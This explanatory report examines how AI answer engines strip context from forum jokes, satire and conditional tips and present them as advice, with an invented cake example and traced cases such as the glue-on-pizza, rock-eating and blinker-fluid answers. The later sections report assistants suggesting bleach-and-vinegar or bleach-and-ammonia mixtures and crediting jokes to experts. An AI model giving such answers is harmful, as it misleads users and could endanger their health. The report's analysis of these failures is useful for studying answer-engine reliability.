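# How AI answer engines turn jokes and stripped-down posts into advice, and whom they credit for it

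## How an AI answer engine turns web pages into an answer

An AI answer engine is a search service that answers questions in its own prose. When a question arrives, it looks up web pages, passes extracts from them to a language model (a program that learned to write by predicting text) and displays what the model writes, usually with links. The most widely seen example is the AI Overview, which Google shows above its ordinary search results. Google opened it to everyone in the United States in May 2024. OpenAI's ChatGPT Search and other services work in broadly the same way.

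Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026. He said AI Mode, the part of Google Search where people hold a longer exchange with the model, had over a billion. By July, Google had combined the two into one search experience, Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. The user counts are Google's own, and they include many people who never chose an AI product but were shown an AI answer when they searched Google.

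Google shows AI Overviews more often when people phrase their searches as questions. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries through Google from a single US location over 40 days in March and April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of all the queries, 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. Trending queries are not a sample of all searches, so the 13.7% can't be taken as Google's general rate. The gap between questions and other queries matters more here, because people who want advice tend to ask questions. Xu and colleagues suspect that inexperienced searchers get the most AI answers because they also tend to phrase their searches as questions.

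### Links, featured snippets and written answers

For decades, search engines such as Google returned a ranked list of links, and readers chose which to open and whom to believe. Someone who opened a forum thread saw all of it, including the title, the usernames and the replies from people laughing at the post.

Featured snippets were a step between lists of links and AI answers. A featured snippet is a box near the top of the results with a short extract, normally from one page, and a link to that page. Google's *AI Overviews*, a May 2024 post about early mistakes, describes featured snippets as another feature that uses AI to pick out key information, and reports that AI Overviews were about as accurate in Google's own tests. A featured snippet can also take a joke out of context, so that part of the problem predates AI Overviews. But the snippet keeps the author's wording, so a reader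 may still catch the tone, whereas an AI Overview rewrites several pages in one uniform tone.

### A joke about a cake

An invented example helps in following the steps. A baking forum has a board for jokes called The Soggy Bottom. On 1 April somebody starts a thread there with the title "Wrong answers only: why did my sponge sink?" A member with the username bassoon_widow posts this:

> It's the low notes. Deep sounds make a sponge drop in the middle, so keep the music off until it has set.

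Nine hundred people upvote the comment. One reply reads "The tuba section is devastated", and another reads "Mine only rises to ABBA". The comment itself is deadpan, but the board, thread title, date, username and replies mark it as a joke.

On a serious baking site, a writer advises readers whose cakes sink to cut the baking powder by a quarter. Two paragraphs later, the writer adds that the advice is for kitchens above 1,000 metres, and that bakers nearer sea level who follow it will get a flat cake.

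Now somebody at sea level asks Google why their cake sank in the middle.

### From the question to a handful of passages

Google's systems first determine whether to show an AI answer. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), an overview should appear only when it adds something beyond the ordinary results and the systems have high confidence in its quality. Google also tries to hold overviews back on highly sensitive or dangerous topics and in data voids, which are questions on which the web has so little serious material that jokes or hoaxes can fill the results. Xu and colleagues point out that Google publishes neither the criteria nor the thresholds. A sinking cake is a common, harmless subject with plenty written about it, so the question will probably get an overview. If Google had shown only links, the reader would have seen the thread's title.

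The model then rewrites the query as a set of related searches and runs them at the same time, which Google calls query fan-out. In its guide for website owners, Google gives the example of a person asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds. That question might produce separate searches for the best herbicides, for removing weeds without chemicals and for preventing them. For the cake, the searches might be "cake sinks oven temperature", "too much baking powder" and "can noise make a cake sink".

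Some of the rewritten searches may omit details that the user typed, such as living at sea level. Fan-out can also lead from a well-covered question into a data void. Suppose that thousands of serious pages deal with sinking cakes, as they do, but hardly any deal with noise. The joke thread, which would have been buried among the results for the original question, would then be close to the best match for one of the rewritten searches.

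Finding the matching text is the retrieval half of retrieval-augmented generation, the technique of fetching passages relevant to a question and giving them to a language model to write from. Google describes its ranking systems only in general terms, but research systems show how the matching commonly works. Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional RAG LLMs*, used a standard method on a collection of Wikipedia passages. One neural network, the query encoder, turned each question into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A passage encoder did the same for each passage. The score of a passage *p* for a query *q* is the inner product of the two vectors:

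$$s(q,p)=E_Q(q)\cdot E_P(p)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}E_Q(q)_i\,E_P(p)_i$$

Here $E_Q$ and $E_P$ are the encoders and *d* is the length of the vectors. To get the score, the system multiplies the two vectors' first numbers together, then their second numbers, and so on, and adds up the results. The encoders are trained so that a question and a passage on the same subject get a high score. Reichman and colleagues kept the 200 highest-scoring passages for each question.

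A simplified version with three numbers shows what the score leaves out. The numbers measure how much a text is about baking, how much it is about noise, and how much of a joke it is. The search "can noise make a cake sink" gets (0.7, 0.7, 0), the bassoon comment gets (0.6, 0.9, 0.7), and a serious paragraph about oven temperature gets (0.9, 0.1, 0).

- Bassoon comment: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.7 = 1.05
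- Oven paragraph: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0 × 0 = 0.70

The comment gets the highest score. Its joking tone doesn't affect the result, because the query has a zero in that position. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, none of them labeled "joking", so tone may slightly raise or lower a real score. Still, the score measures whether a passage is about the question, not whether its author meant it.

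Search engines rank pages on other signals as well as similarity. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes at length a description Google published in November 2026 of how its AI features choose their sources. According to Google, its index holds signals about topicality, freshness and more, and for an AI Overview its systems start from the ranked results and check that they are relevant to the query. Such signals can count against a joke board if Google's systems recognise it as one. But a freshness signal uses a date of 1 April to measure a post's age, not to identify it as a joke, and nine hundred votes for a funny post, if they affect the ranking at all, can be mistaken for approval of its advice.

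Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. They infer that Google picks these sources by a different mechanism from its ordinary ranking. Fan-out alone might explain much of the difference, since each extra search has its own first page. Either way, someone reading the cake answer can't count on finding the joke thread in the search results below it.

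Forums, blogs and video comments are user-generated content, which the public publishes without editorial review. Search companies want it because it holds experience that nobody else has written down. Google tells website owners that its AI features can draw on blogs, videos and forum discussions, and that a unique viewpoint can help a page stand out. A good joke answer, like a good first-hand tip, differs from what every other page offers. In its 2024 post, Google praised forums as a source of first-hand information but conceded that they had led to some poor advice, such as putting glue on pizza.

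A passage is the piece of a page that the system retrieves and passes to the model, often without the text around it. In the experiment by Reichman and colleagues, the collection was already split into passages before scoring. Google describes the reverse order, in which its systems rank pages first, then take "snippets" from them and pass these to the model as the basis for the overview. Google also tells website owners that they don't need to split up their pages for AI, since its systems can find the relevant piece.

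Context stripping is the loss of the parts of a source that fix its meaning or safe use, such as tone, replies, conditions and warnings. Most of it happens when the engine cuts the relevant piece out of a page. In the forum thread, that piece is bassoon_widow's two sentences. The title "Wrong answers only" is above them, the tuba reply is below them, and the name of the board was never in the comment. On the baking site, the relevant piece is the advice on baking powder, and the line about altitude is two paragraphs away. Outsiders do not know how long Google's snippets are or what is included with them, though a thread title may well be. A reply or a distant warning is less likely to be included because it may not resemble the query, as with "The tuba section is devastated," which does not mention cakes.

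### From the passages to the finished page

The model now writes an answer from the question and the snippets. Google says that it built AI Overviews to show only information that high-quality web results support. For AI Mode, it also trained a version of its Gemini model with rewards for statements that are likely to be accurate and that the input material backs up. Both measures push the model towards its sources, but that doesn't help much if the source is a joke, because the bassoon comment does back up the statement that deep sounds make a sponge drop. The reward for accuracy could help, together with whatever the model has learned about baking.

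Tone is a particular weakness of systems built this way. Reichman and colleagues observed that the usual tests for retrieval-augmented generation feed the model neutral, factual text in the manner of Wikipedia, while the open web is full of sarcasm and irony. They also argued that a model pays less attention to connotation unless its instructions ask for it. And whatever the model makes of the tone of its sources, its own prose flattens it. The finished answer might read:

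> Cakes often sink because the oven is too cool or the door was opened early. Reduce the baking powder by a quarter. Bakers also recommend avoiding deep sounds near the oven until the sponge has set.

The last sentence makes a second error by presenting one person's punchline, posted under a comic username, as a recommendation from "bakers". This is misattribution, which means crediting a statement to a person or body that did not make it, or did not mean it as presented. It can happen without bad faith and with hardly any distortion. The model has to give the sentence a subject, and it no longer has the username that would have shown the post was a joke.

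According to Google, the model writes from the web results and then links to pages that support what it has written, a step the company calls corroboration. An earlier Google guide, *AI features and your website*, said the models identify more supporting pages while the response is still being generated. A link therefore marks a page that agrees with the sentence, which may not be the page the sentence came from. If a careless blogger had copied the bassoon tip into a list of baking secrets, the link could lead to the blog, where nothing shows that the tip was a joke. If several blogs had copied it, they would look like independent sources.

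Google checks the response and then, as the last step, lays it out. Links may appear as small icons in the text, as grouped cards or as a carousel with site names and article titles. Google balances relevance and quality against a tidy layout and a varied set of sources, so a page used in the answer may get a prominent card or a barely visible icon. Google also truncates long overviews by default, so a warning kept through every earlier step can still be hidden until the reader presses "Show more". Xu and colleagues had to make their software press that button to record whole answers.

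Google has been adding some context back. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search* reports that Google is placing links nearer the text they support and adding previews of discussions and, on desktop computers, of linked pages. In October 2026, *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced clearer links and more context about sources. A preview that included the words "Wrong answers only" would restore much of the context missing from the cake answer, at least for readers who look at it.

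### Four different failures

Bad AI answers have different causes, and a remedy for one kind of failure may not fix another, but people tend to call them all hallucinations.

*Invention* is when the model adds a claim that none of its sources contain. If the cake answer had included a step to rest the batter overnight, and no retrieved page mentioned resting, that step would be an invention.

In *misreporting*, the engine misstates what a sincere source says. For example, a baker writes that opening the oven door in the first twenty minutes makes a sponge cake sink, and the engine advises opening the door during that time to stop the cake from sinking.

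In a *faithful report of an insincere source*, the model accurately passes on something the author did not mean. Examples include the advice on deep sounds and answers that draw on satire, hoaxes and trolling. Google said of one such case in 2024 that the overview had "faithfully linked" to a satirical page.

A *missing condition* turns sound advice into bad advice by leaving out when it applies. For example, cutting the baking powder by a quarter is right at 1,500 metres, but an answer that leaves out the altitude misleads someone baking at sea level. The source was sincere, and every word in the answer is on the page. A strict reader could call any dropped condition a misreport, but the distinction is still useful because only a misreport puts something into the answer that the source contradicts.

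Google's main defence of AI Overviews, made in 2024, is that the model writes from retrieved pages and so generally does not make things up as other language models might. The company said errors usually occur because the system misreads a query or a nuance of language, or because the web has little good information. The point about invention is fair, but Google also comes close to admitting that retrieval does not prevent the other errors. In 2025 it acknowledged that its AI features may "misinterpret web content or miss context".

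The same difficulty affects attempts to measure the problem. The natural test of an answer is its grounding, or how well the pages it cites support its statements. A checker splits the answer into single statements, opens the page cited for each, and looks for support. Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 statements this way and found 11.0% unsupported.

Two pieces of advice in the cake answer fail that test. No cited page contains the overnight rest, and the page contradicts the advice to open the oven door. The advice on deep sounds passes because it appears in the thread almost word for word. The advice to use a quarter less baking powder also passes. Checking the answer one statement at a time even makes a missing condition harder to see, because the checker looks up only what the answer contains, and the answer leaves out the kitchen's altitude.

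A more demanding check could catch both. It would require reading the whole page, including the title and replies, and judging whether someone who had read all of it would accept the statement as advice for this particular user. A person can do that for the forum thread in a few seconds. An automatic checker can do it only if it receives the parts of the page that were cut and recognizes the joke. Where the link leads to the blogger's copy, even the whole page is not enough, because the joke was already missing when the answer engine retrieved the page.

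## Cases in which jokes and satire were given as advice

Within ten days of the American launch of AI Overviews on 14 May 2024, people were sharing screenshots of absurd answers. Many were genuine, but others were forgeries that looked so similar that some news outlets published both together. Any account of these cases needs a way to tell the genuine screenshots from the forged ones.

### Real answers and faked screenshots

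A screenshot alone proves little, because it is easy to alter. It is reasonable to accept a case if someone other than the first poster entered the query and got the same answer, someone found the page the answer drew on, or the company confirmed it. Finding the page is the weakest evidence of the three, because a forger could start from a real joke and write a fake answer to match. The page is stronger evidence when the answer also links to it.

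A case that fails this test may still be real, because a genuine answer could disappear before anyone else tried the query. In Tom's Hardware's *17 cringe-worthy Google AI answers demonstrate the problem with training*, the editor Avram Piltch collected answers he got from Google himself between 15 and 25 May 2024. He warned readers that they might get different answers or none, partly because Google was blocking the most controversial queries by hand.

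In the best-known fake, Google appeared to tell a depressed person to jump off a bridge, citing a Reddit user. The New York Times' *Google's A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) at first treated the answer as real. On 24 May the newspaper published a correction, citing a Google spokeswoman who said it was fake. Four days later The New Daily (2024) listed the answer among the advice that users had received. Quartz described it as a viral case in the same article that quoted Google's denial.

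Another screenshot, posted on X on 23 May, showed an overview with the statement that it is always safe to leave a dog in a hot car. It drew more than 51,000 likes within a day, according to Know Your Meme. Neowin published it next to the glue answer, which was real, and said the dog answer's apparent source was the lyrics of a fictional Beatles song.

In its post of 30 May, Google said that faked screenshots had implied that AI Overviews gave dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression. "Those AI Overviews never appeared," the company wrote. The claims still circulate. Sensai's *Google AI is Lying?*, an undated online lesson for beginners, lists advice to smoke during pregnancy alongside the advice about rocks and glue.

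These three answers don't belong in a list of documented cases. The only evidence for them is screenshots, and the Times withdrew the one it had used. The main ground for calling them forgeries is Google's word. Google has an interest in denying the worst answers, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. But the answers' plausibility isn't evidence that they are real, because the forgers copied the traits of genuine answers, including the Reddit user as a source and the comic song mistaken for fact.

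### Glue, rocks, blinker fluid and scissors

The glue answer has all three kinds of support. On 22 May an X user posted Google's overview for the query "cheese not sticking to pizza", which advised adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce. Piltch entered "cheese won't stick to pizza" and got glue as one of several tips. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the advice to a comment that a Reddit user called Fucksmith had posted 11 years earlier. Morris (2024) noted in *Google’s AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza* that the answer repeated the comment almost word for word. Google itself later cited the glue tip as an example of bad advice from a forum.

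The model's wording varied. 404 Media quoted a version in which the glue gives the sauce "more tackiness", but Tom's Hardware got one in which the glue is meant "to prevent tackiness". That reverses the joke's reasoning, because preventing tackiness would leave the cheese as loose as before.

Someone who opened the Reddit thread would have seen the username, the age of the comment and the conversation around it. Ars Technica's *Google’s “AI Overview” can give false, misleading, and dangerous answers* (2024) described the commenter as obviously trying to troll an ongoing thread. The overview included none of this context, either in the answer, which listed the glue among ordinary kitchen tips, or in the small source boxes below it. 404 Media connected the episode with a deal under which Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for its data, but Google's search engine could have reached a public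 comment from 2013 without the deal.

Molloy (2024) reported in *Google's AI-Generated Search Results Keep Citing The Onion* that when someone searched for "how many rocks should I eat each day", Google's AI overview credited "UC Berkeley geologists" with recommending at least one small rock a day. The advice and its attribution to geologists came from a 2021 article in the Onion, an American satirical newspaper. The overview linked instead to ResFrac, a fracking software company that had copied the Onion's text onto its own site.

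ResFrac's page *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021) reproduces the opening of an Onion satire and links to the rest. The company posted it because the geophysicist in the Onion's photograph was one of its advisers, an in-joke that its customers would understand without a label. In May 2024 ResFrac added a note welcoming its "AI visitors" and confirming that Google's overview had listed the page as a source.

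Anyone who reads even the short extract to the end can tell it is satire. The invented Dr Joseph Granger suggests hiding loose rocks in peanut butter or ice cream, and the last sentence describes overzealous Americans going to hospital after trying to eat boulders. But the first sentence, which contains the recommendation and names the university, reads like any other health story and best matches the query. The overview repeated that sentence's claim and credited it to Berkeley, so a real university appeared to endorse eating rocks. The model copied this false credit from The Onion, whose readers know to discount it.

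Piltch could not get the rocks answer with the wording that others had used, but it appeared when he changed "eat" to "consume". Google may have blocked a phrase without fixing the underlying problem, though chance variation could also explain the difference. He speculated that the link went to ResFrac because Google had excluded the Onion as a source but had not caught a copy on a professional site, though he did not know whether Google had excluded it. According to One Foot Tsunami's *Warning* (2024), ordinary search results contained the same nonsense, but the source was easier to see there.

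"Blinker fluid" is an old joke among people who work on cars, who send novices to the shop for a bottle of it. Turn signals are electric and use no fluid. Gizmodo's *Uh Oh, Google’s New AI Overview is Giving Out Wrong Information* reported that an X user had typed "blinker not making sound" and received the joke as a repair tip. Ars Technica traced the advice to a troll on the Good Sam forum for owners of camper vans and motorhomes. The loss differed from that in the glue case because a joke like this one often carries no marker. Its humour depends on a deadpan delivery and on everyone but the victim knowing better, so quoting the whole post might not have been enough to show that it was a joke.

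TechSpot questioned the fairness of that test because the query in Ars Technica's screenshot already contained the word "fluid", which doesn't belong in a question about turn signals except to set up the joke. On that view, the model was trying to cover every word of the search and found the one place where they all occurred. The objection holds for that screenshot but not for the query Gizmodo reported, which a puzzled driver could easily type.

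The fourth answer concerned the health benefits of running with scissors. The overview called it a "cardio exercise that some say is effective", which Ars Technica traced to a 2022 post on a site named Little Old Lady Comedy. Another version said that the activity would "improve your pores and give you strength", according to Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*. Readers who checked the link would have seen from the site's name that the post was a joke, but the phrase "some say" presented one comic writer's claim as the opinion of several unnamed people.

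Google has not specifically mentioned the scissors or the blinker fluid, so the evidence for those two cases comes from news reports. Ars Technica wrote that it had replicated many of the answers in its galleries, and it credited the screenshots of these two to its own writer, Kyle Orland.

In a less famous example from Tom's Hardware, Piltch asked for the "societal benefits of nuclear war" and received a list that included greater human diversity and an end to economic uncertainty. The overview cited a sarcastic Guardian column by Dean Burnett. Nobody will act on this answer, but it shows that the problem extended beyond anonymous forum users to a well-known newspaper, whose column would have passed a filter that favours reputable publishers.

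### Google's explanation and the data void

In Google's first response, a spokesperson told reporters that the examples came from "generally very uncommon queries" and that the vast majority of overviews gave high-quality information. The company also told The New York Times that some examples were doctored or that it could not reproduce them.

In a post on 30 May, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, went further and distinguished several causes. One was the data void, and her example was the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Almost nobody had searched for that before the screenshots spread, and hardly any websites had addressed it seriously.

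Such gaps exist because patients don't ask how many rocks to eat each day, so doctors don't write pages about it. A satirist does write one because the question is absurd, and the search engine ranks it first because little else matches the query. With a list of links, the reader can often tell that the results are poor, since the top one is a parody and the next few are about something else. An overview written from the same results is as long and sounds as confident as one about headaches, so the reader can no longer tell how weak its sources are.

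Leading questions are especially likely to hit data voids. A search for the health benefits of running with scissors excludes most sensible pages, which would say there are none and would seldom use those words. Piltch found that searches beginning "health benefits of" reliably produced strange answers. Adding "fluid" to a question about a turn signal probably has a similar effect, because it steers the search away from thousands of repair guides and towards people telling the joke.

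The glue suggestion does not fit this pattern, because many cooks have written about cheese sliding off pizza, and the overview included some of their advice. Google explained the glue separately, as an instance of "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums". That seems right, and it makes the glue case more worrying. Users can avoid most data voids by not asking silly questions, but how to keep cheese on a pizza is a sensible question, and Google's remark about uncommon queries is of little use to someone who asks it.

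Google also acknowledged that a small number of overviews had misinterpreted the language on a page. It gave no example, but Morris described an answer that fits. When asked which presidents had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Google listed several with graduation dates long after their deaths, including 2005 for Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845. The university's page was a light-hearted list of alumni who shared their names with presidents, and its dates were correct for those alumni. Google's answer was false because it left out the page's one-sentence explanation that they were namesakes.

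Reid's post says that testing before the launch included attempts to provoke bad answers, and it blames part of the trouble on "nonsensical new searches, seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results". This is partly fair, since people competed to find worse examples once the first screenshots had spread. But Reid also concedes that the searches exposed real weaknesses, and announces changes to how Google handles satire, forum content and nonsensical questions.

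Google wrote in the post that it had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries on which an overview appeared. The figure covers only policy violations that Google found, counted against unique queries that showed an overview, so it is narrower than the error rate it resembles.

The numerator is the number of content policy violations that Google found, which it describes in the post as information that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise violative. An answer can be wrong without breaking such a policy. For example, an overview that sends a driver to buy blinker fluid may well not count, because it only wastes the driver's time. Google did not say whether the answers about glue or rocks counted. It also did not explain in the post how it looked for violations or how many answers it examined.

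The published rate is based on unique queries, so a question counts once whether one person asks it or a million do. If overviews appeared on 70 million different queries and Google found nine violations, the rate would be below one in 7 million whether those nine overviews had reached nine people or nine hundred thousand. The rate therefore doesn't show what share of people saw a bad answer. That share may have been even lower than the rate suggests, since bad answers tended to appear on rare queries, or higher if any of them appeared on a popular search.

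For ordinary mistakes, the post only compares AI answers with featured snippets and gives no rate for either. The number of jokes passed off as advice could therefore be very small or much larger and still be consistent with the figure of one in 7 million.

### How the glue came back

In the days after the first glue answer, Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, made a pizza with an eighth of a cup of glue in the sauce and ate it. She warned readers in her article not to try this at home, and Pixel Envy's *Google's A.I. Answers Said to Put Glue in Pizza* included the warning when it quoted her.

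In June a developer named Colin McMillen noticed that Google was recommending glue again, this time for the query "how much glue to add to pizza". The Verge ran the search and got an overview that cited Notopoulos for suggesting an eighth of a cup. The overview left out her warning and the fact that she was making fun of Google. 9to5Google noted that a featured snippet used the same information, so that older feature had failed in the same way. No overview appeared when 9to5Google later tried the search, or when Roytburg and her colleagues at Fortune tried it on 12 June.

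The first time, Google's system had retrieved the joke itself. The second time, it retrieved a truthful news article that described the joke, and the model treated the description as a recommendation. Readers can easily tell giving advice from reporting that someone else gave it, but the two can look the same in a short extract, which has the quantity and the ingredient but may leave out the surrounding mockery.

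The changes Google had announced less than two weeks earlier were poorly suited to this route, because they limited satire and user-generated content, and Business Insider is neither. Before May 2024, "how much glue to add to pizza" was a data void, like the question about rocks. By June many pages mentioned glue and pizza together, but they were all reporting on a mistake rather than offering cooking advice.

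The reporter at The Verge joked that every article about such errors was "training the AI to be wronger". In fact, the system only had to find the new articles when it searched, not be trained on them. Roytburg compared the result to Google bombing, a prank of the 2000s in which people linked a phrase such as "miserable failure" to a politician's page until the page ranked first in searches for that phrase. Repetition affected the search results in both cases, but the Google bombers intended this, while the reporters were trying to warn people.

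The failure was avoidable. The Verge put the question to Perplexity, a rival answer engine, which advised strongly against glue and explained where the meme had come from. ChatGPT did not recommend glue either. One query to each service is a limited comparison, but Perplexity's explanation shows that an answer engine could draw the right conclusion from the story of the glue.

### Cases since 2024

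Reporters have since traced a few more overviews to jokes. In February 2025 Google told people in Australia that their computers ran on microscopic bees. The journalist behind Alex Reviews Tech searched for "bees in my computer", got the same answer, and traced it to an April Fools' Day post from 2021. He noted that results seemed to vary between countries, and thought that hardly anyone would make this search unless they had an infestation. That makes it a data void much like the rocks example.

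The academic commentary *New sources of inaccuracy?* uses the bees to open a discussion of AI hallucinations as a new kind of misinformation. "Hallucination" is a poor label here, because a person made up the bees as a joke and the model repeated it.

Two months later Ben Black, who runs a community news site in the Welsh town of Cwmbran, searched for his old April Fools' stories. In 2020 he had written that Guinness World Records had recognised the town for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He had made up the number and a quotation from a resident. BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news* (2025) reports that he found Google's overview saying the town "reportedly" held the record. Malwarebytes' *Google AI taken for a ride by April Fools’ Day joke* (2025) covered the case the following week.

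Black marked the story as a prank on the afternoon he published it. The next day he found that a larger national news site had copied it without permission, and he could not get the copy taken down. When he searched in 2025, a website for learner drivers was also presenting the record as real, and its article appeared directly below the overview in his screenshot. Nobody outside Google can say which page the model drew on. If it was one of the copies, Black's label could not have helped, because it was only on his own site.

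In June 2025, Google and Meta AI both repeated a joke from the Beaverton, a Canadian satirical site, as fact. Janel Comeau had written an article for the site called *Cape Breton to create new, more annoying time zone between Atlantic and Newfoundland time*. When people asked whether Cape Breton had its own time zone, Google's answer placed the island 12 minutes ahead of mainland Nova Scotia. Meta AI's answer was that residents felt ignored and wanted to assert their presence, a paraphrase of a quotation Comeau had made up for the island's mayor, supposedly speaking from a pizza restaurant.

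Daily Hive (2025) published screenshots of both answers, but the Google one no longer appeared when it ran the search on 11 June. The first result was an ordinary time-zone site, and the second was Comeau's article. Comeau said that both companies had drawn on her article. Olson (2025) passed her statement on to a mailing list for people who maintain time-zone data and advised them to watch out for Cape Breton on the next 1 April.

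In the most recent example, from June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI falsely told people that Donald Trump had died of rabies, as Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reported. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) attributed the answer to a prank on the AI. In the bee and roundabout cases, the writers wanted to amuse human readers and weren't thinking of answer engines.

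All four are false statements of fact rather than instructions, so they are weaker evidence about advice than the glue or blinker fluid cases. Reddit Answers, the forum's own answer engine, did give advice when it suggested heroin and kratom, a herbal extract, to people interested in pain management. But 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* does not trace those suggestions to a joke, and the people who wrote the underlying posts may have been serious. After 2024, there are few cases in which advice has been reliably traced to a joke.

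One witness thinks this reflects real progress. At the end of 2025, Notopoulos wrote in Business Insider's *Google AI Overviews had the last laugh this year* (2025) that the overviews had improved a lot and that she now used them all the time. She wrote this despite having every professional reason to keep looking for another error like the glue pizza. But this is one person's experience, and reports might also become rarer for other reasons. A silly answer was international news in May 2024, when the feature was days old, but an editor might well turn down the same story two years later.

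### Why cases cannot give a rate

One well-traced case is enough to prove that a failure can happen, but several together also show the different ways it happens, which matters to anyone trying to prevent it. Google could have avoided the scissors answer by excluding comedy sites, but that would not have caught the advice about rocks, which was on a software company's blog. Judging publishers by their reliability would not have kept out the glue advice the second time it appeared.

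These cases can't show how often jokes become advice, because that would require knowing how many answers people received and checking a fair sample of them. People found many of the cases by looking for errors, and others were noticed only because the joke's author happened to check. Black found the overview repeating his roundabout record while he was checking on his own old stories. If he hadn't looked, it might have gone on repeating the record to anyone who asked about roads in Wales.

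People share the cases they can recognise as wrong. Almost everybody knows not to eat glue, so a glue recipe is funny and spreads in hours. Readers have more trouble spotting a joke in a field that is new to them, as with the blinker fluid. A sound tip that has lost its condition is even harder to spot, because nothing about it looks odd. A baker at sea level who cuts the baking powder, following a tip meant for high altitudes, and gets a flat cake probably won't suspect the tip.

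## Cases of dangerous advice about chemicals, food and health

Leaving a condition out of advice about bleach or a cancer patient's diet could put someone in hospital, whereas the same mistake in baking advice ruins one cake. The dangerous advice can also look sensible. Vinegar and bleach are both common cleaners, so a reader who doesn't know that they react with each other has no reason to distrust an answer that mentions both.

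Jokes seem to play a smaller part in these cases than the famous glue answer might suggest. The news reports about bleach do not name a joke as the source of any answer, and the best-documented poisoning began with a serious question about diet.

### Bleach and vinegar

Mixing bleach with vinegar or another acid releases chlorine gas, and mixing it with ammonia releases a toxic gas called chloramine, according to the Georgia Department of Public Health's *Dangerous Household Cleaning Combinations*.

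In May 2024, within days of the American launch of AI Overviews, a Google overview on how to clean a washing machine recommended chlorine bleach and vinegar. Carpineti (2024) reported in *Google's AI Overviews Is Returning Bizarre And Even Dangerous Results* that the expanded version included instructions to use one after the other. He argued that the overview should have been "screaming about not using them together". Readers who didn't expand the answer may have seen only the names of the two products.

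Using bleach and vinegar one after the other is still dangerous. In its advice on bleach and acids, the Missouri Poison Center mentions people who start cleaning a bathroom with bleach and then use vinegar.

The evidence that this overview was real is much weaker than it is for the glue answer. Carpineti names no source page and doesn't say that he ran the search himself. Popular Science's *Google’s AI Overview tells you to eat glue. (Don’t.)* listed "make chlorine gas to clean your washing machine" among answers that might be edited hoax images. Carpineti describes a slightly different answer, so the two articles may be about different screenshots. If the overview was genuine, it probably left out a condition, since recommending either product by itself can be reasonable. But without the source, nobody can rule out that some web page recommended both. Neither article mentions an injury.

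A similar answer from March 2026 has much better support. A Reddit user asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, how to get black mould off a washing machine's rubber gasket. Android Authority's *Alexa’s latest AI blunder could have sent someone to the hospital* (2026) quotes Alexa's advice to clean it "with white vinegar, chlorine bleach, baking soda, and dish soap". Alexa named a cleaning-tips site as its source. Amazon did not dispute the answer and said it had quickly put in a fix.

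Accounts of that source differ. TechIssuesToday looked at the article and found bleach and vinegar under separate methods, each with its own steps and precautions. If so, Alexa misreported the article by turning alternatives into what sounded like a single recipe and leaving out the precautions. Android Authority's later update, published with Amazon's statement, blames the article, which it says joined the products with "and" where it should have used "or".

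Both accounts could be true. Many advice pages describe several methods separately and also list them together in one summary sentence. A system looking for the best match to a question about mould on a washer would favour that sentence, because it mentions the washer, the mould and every product. Alexa would then have accurately repeated a sincere but careless sentence and left out the rest of the page, which corrected it.

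Amazon says it has stopped Alexa from using the article. That removes one bad page if the article was at fault, but if the fault lay in how Alexa condensed a sound article, the same thing can happen again with another.

Some Reddit users defended the answer, saying it only listed options. The article shows where one method ends and the next begins, but that separation is lost when the list is read aloud. The user who posted the exchange had recognised the danger, and neither outlet reports that anyone mixed the products.

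A 2021 Alexa case is more similar to the jokes. Alexa suggested that a child try a dangerous "challenge" with a coin and a phone charger. According to TechIssuesToday, it had taken the wording from the web without the surrounding warning. Amazon updated Alexa after the reports. In June 2024, the glue advice reappeared in much the same way as the challenge had.

### Mixtures without a source

Two other well-known bleach stories involve chatbots, and the reports on them do not identify a web page behind either answer.

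In 2025 a Reddit user asked ChatGPT for help with cleaning some bins. According to Futurism's *ChatGPT Tells User to Mix Bleach and Vinegar*, ChatGPT suggested a cleaning solution containing vinegar, with bleach as an optional extra. It warned in capitals that nobody should ever mix the two, but only after the user pointed out the mistake. The evidence is the user's own post, which reports a fright and no injury. If the exchange happened as described, ChatGPT seems to have made up the advice.

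The Pak'nSave case dates from August 2023, after the New Zealand supermarket chain had launched a recipe bot for leftovers. Business Insider's *A supermarket experimented with AI to generate meal ideas for leftovers* (2023) explains that the bot ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, and made recipes from three or more ingredients that the customer typed in. A customer named Liam Hehir entered water, bleach and ammonia. According to DailyAI, the bot offered him an "aromatic water mix" and called it "the perfect nonalcoholic beverage to quench your thirst". Hehir and DailyAI both wrote that the mixture would produce chlorine gas, though the usual danger of mixing bleach with ammonia is chloramine.

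Hehir supplied the chemicals himself, presumably to see what the bot would do with them. The bot had been built to combine whatever it received, so it invented a recipe in response to a provocation. There is no sign that anyone drank the result. *Supermarket chatbot raises eyebrows after generating toxic gas, poisonous jelly recipes* (SBS News, 2023) reported that Pak'nSave complained of people using the tool "not for its intended purpose" and promised to keep adjusting its controls. The bot also opened with a notice that no human reviewed the recipes and that users must rely on their own judgement. That notice is little help to someone who doesn't know that bleach and ammonia react.

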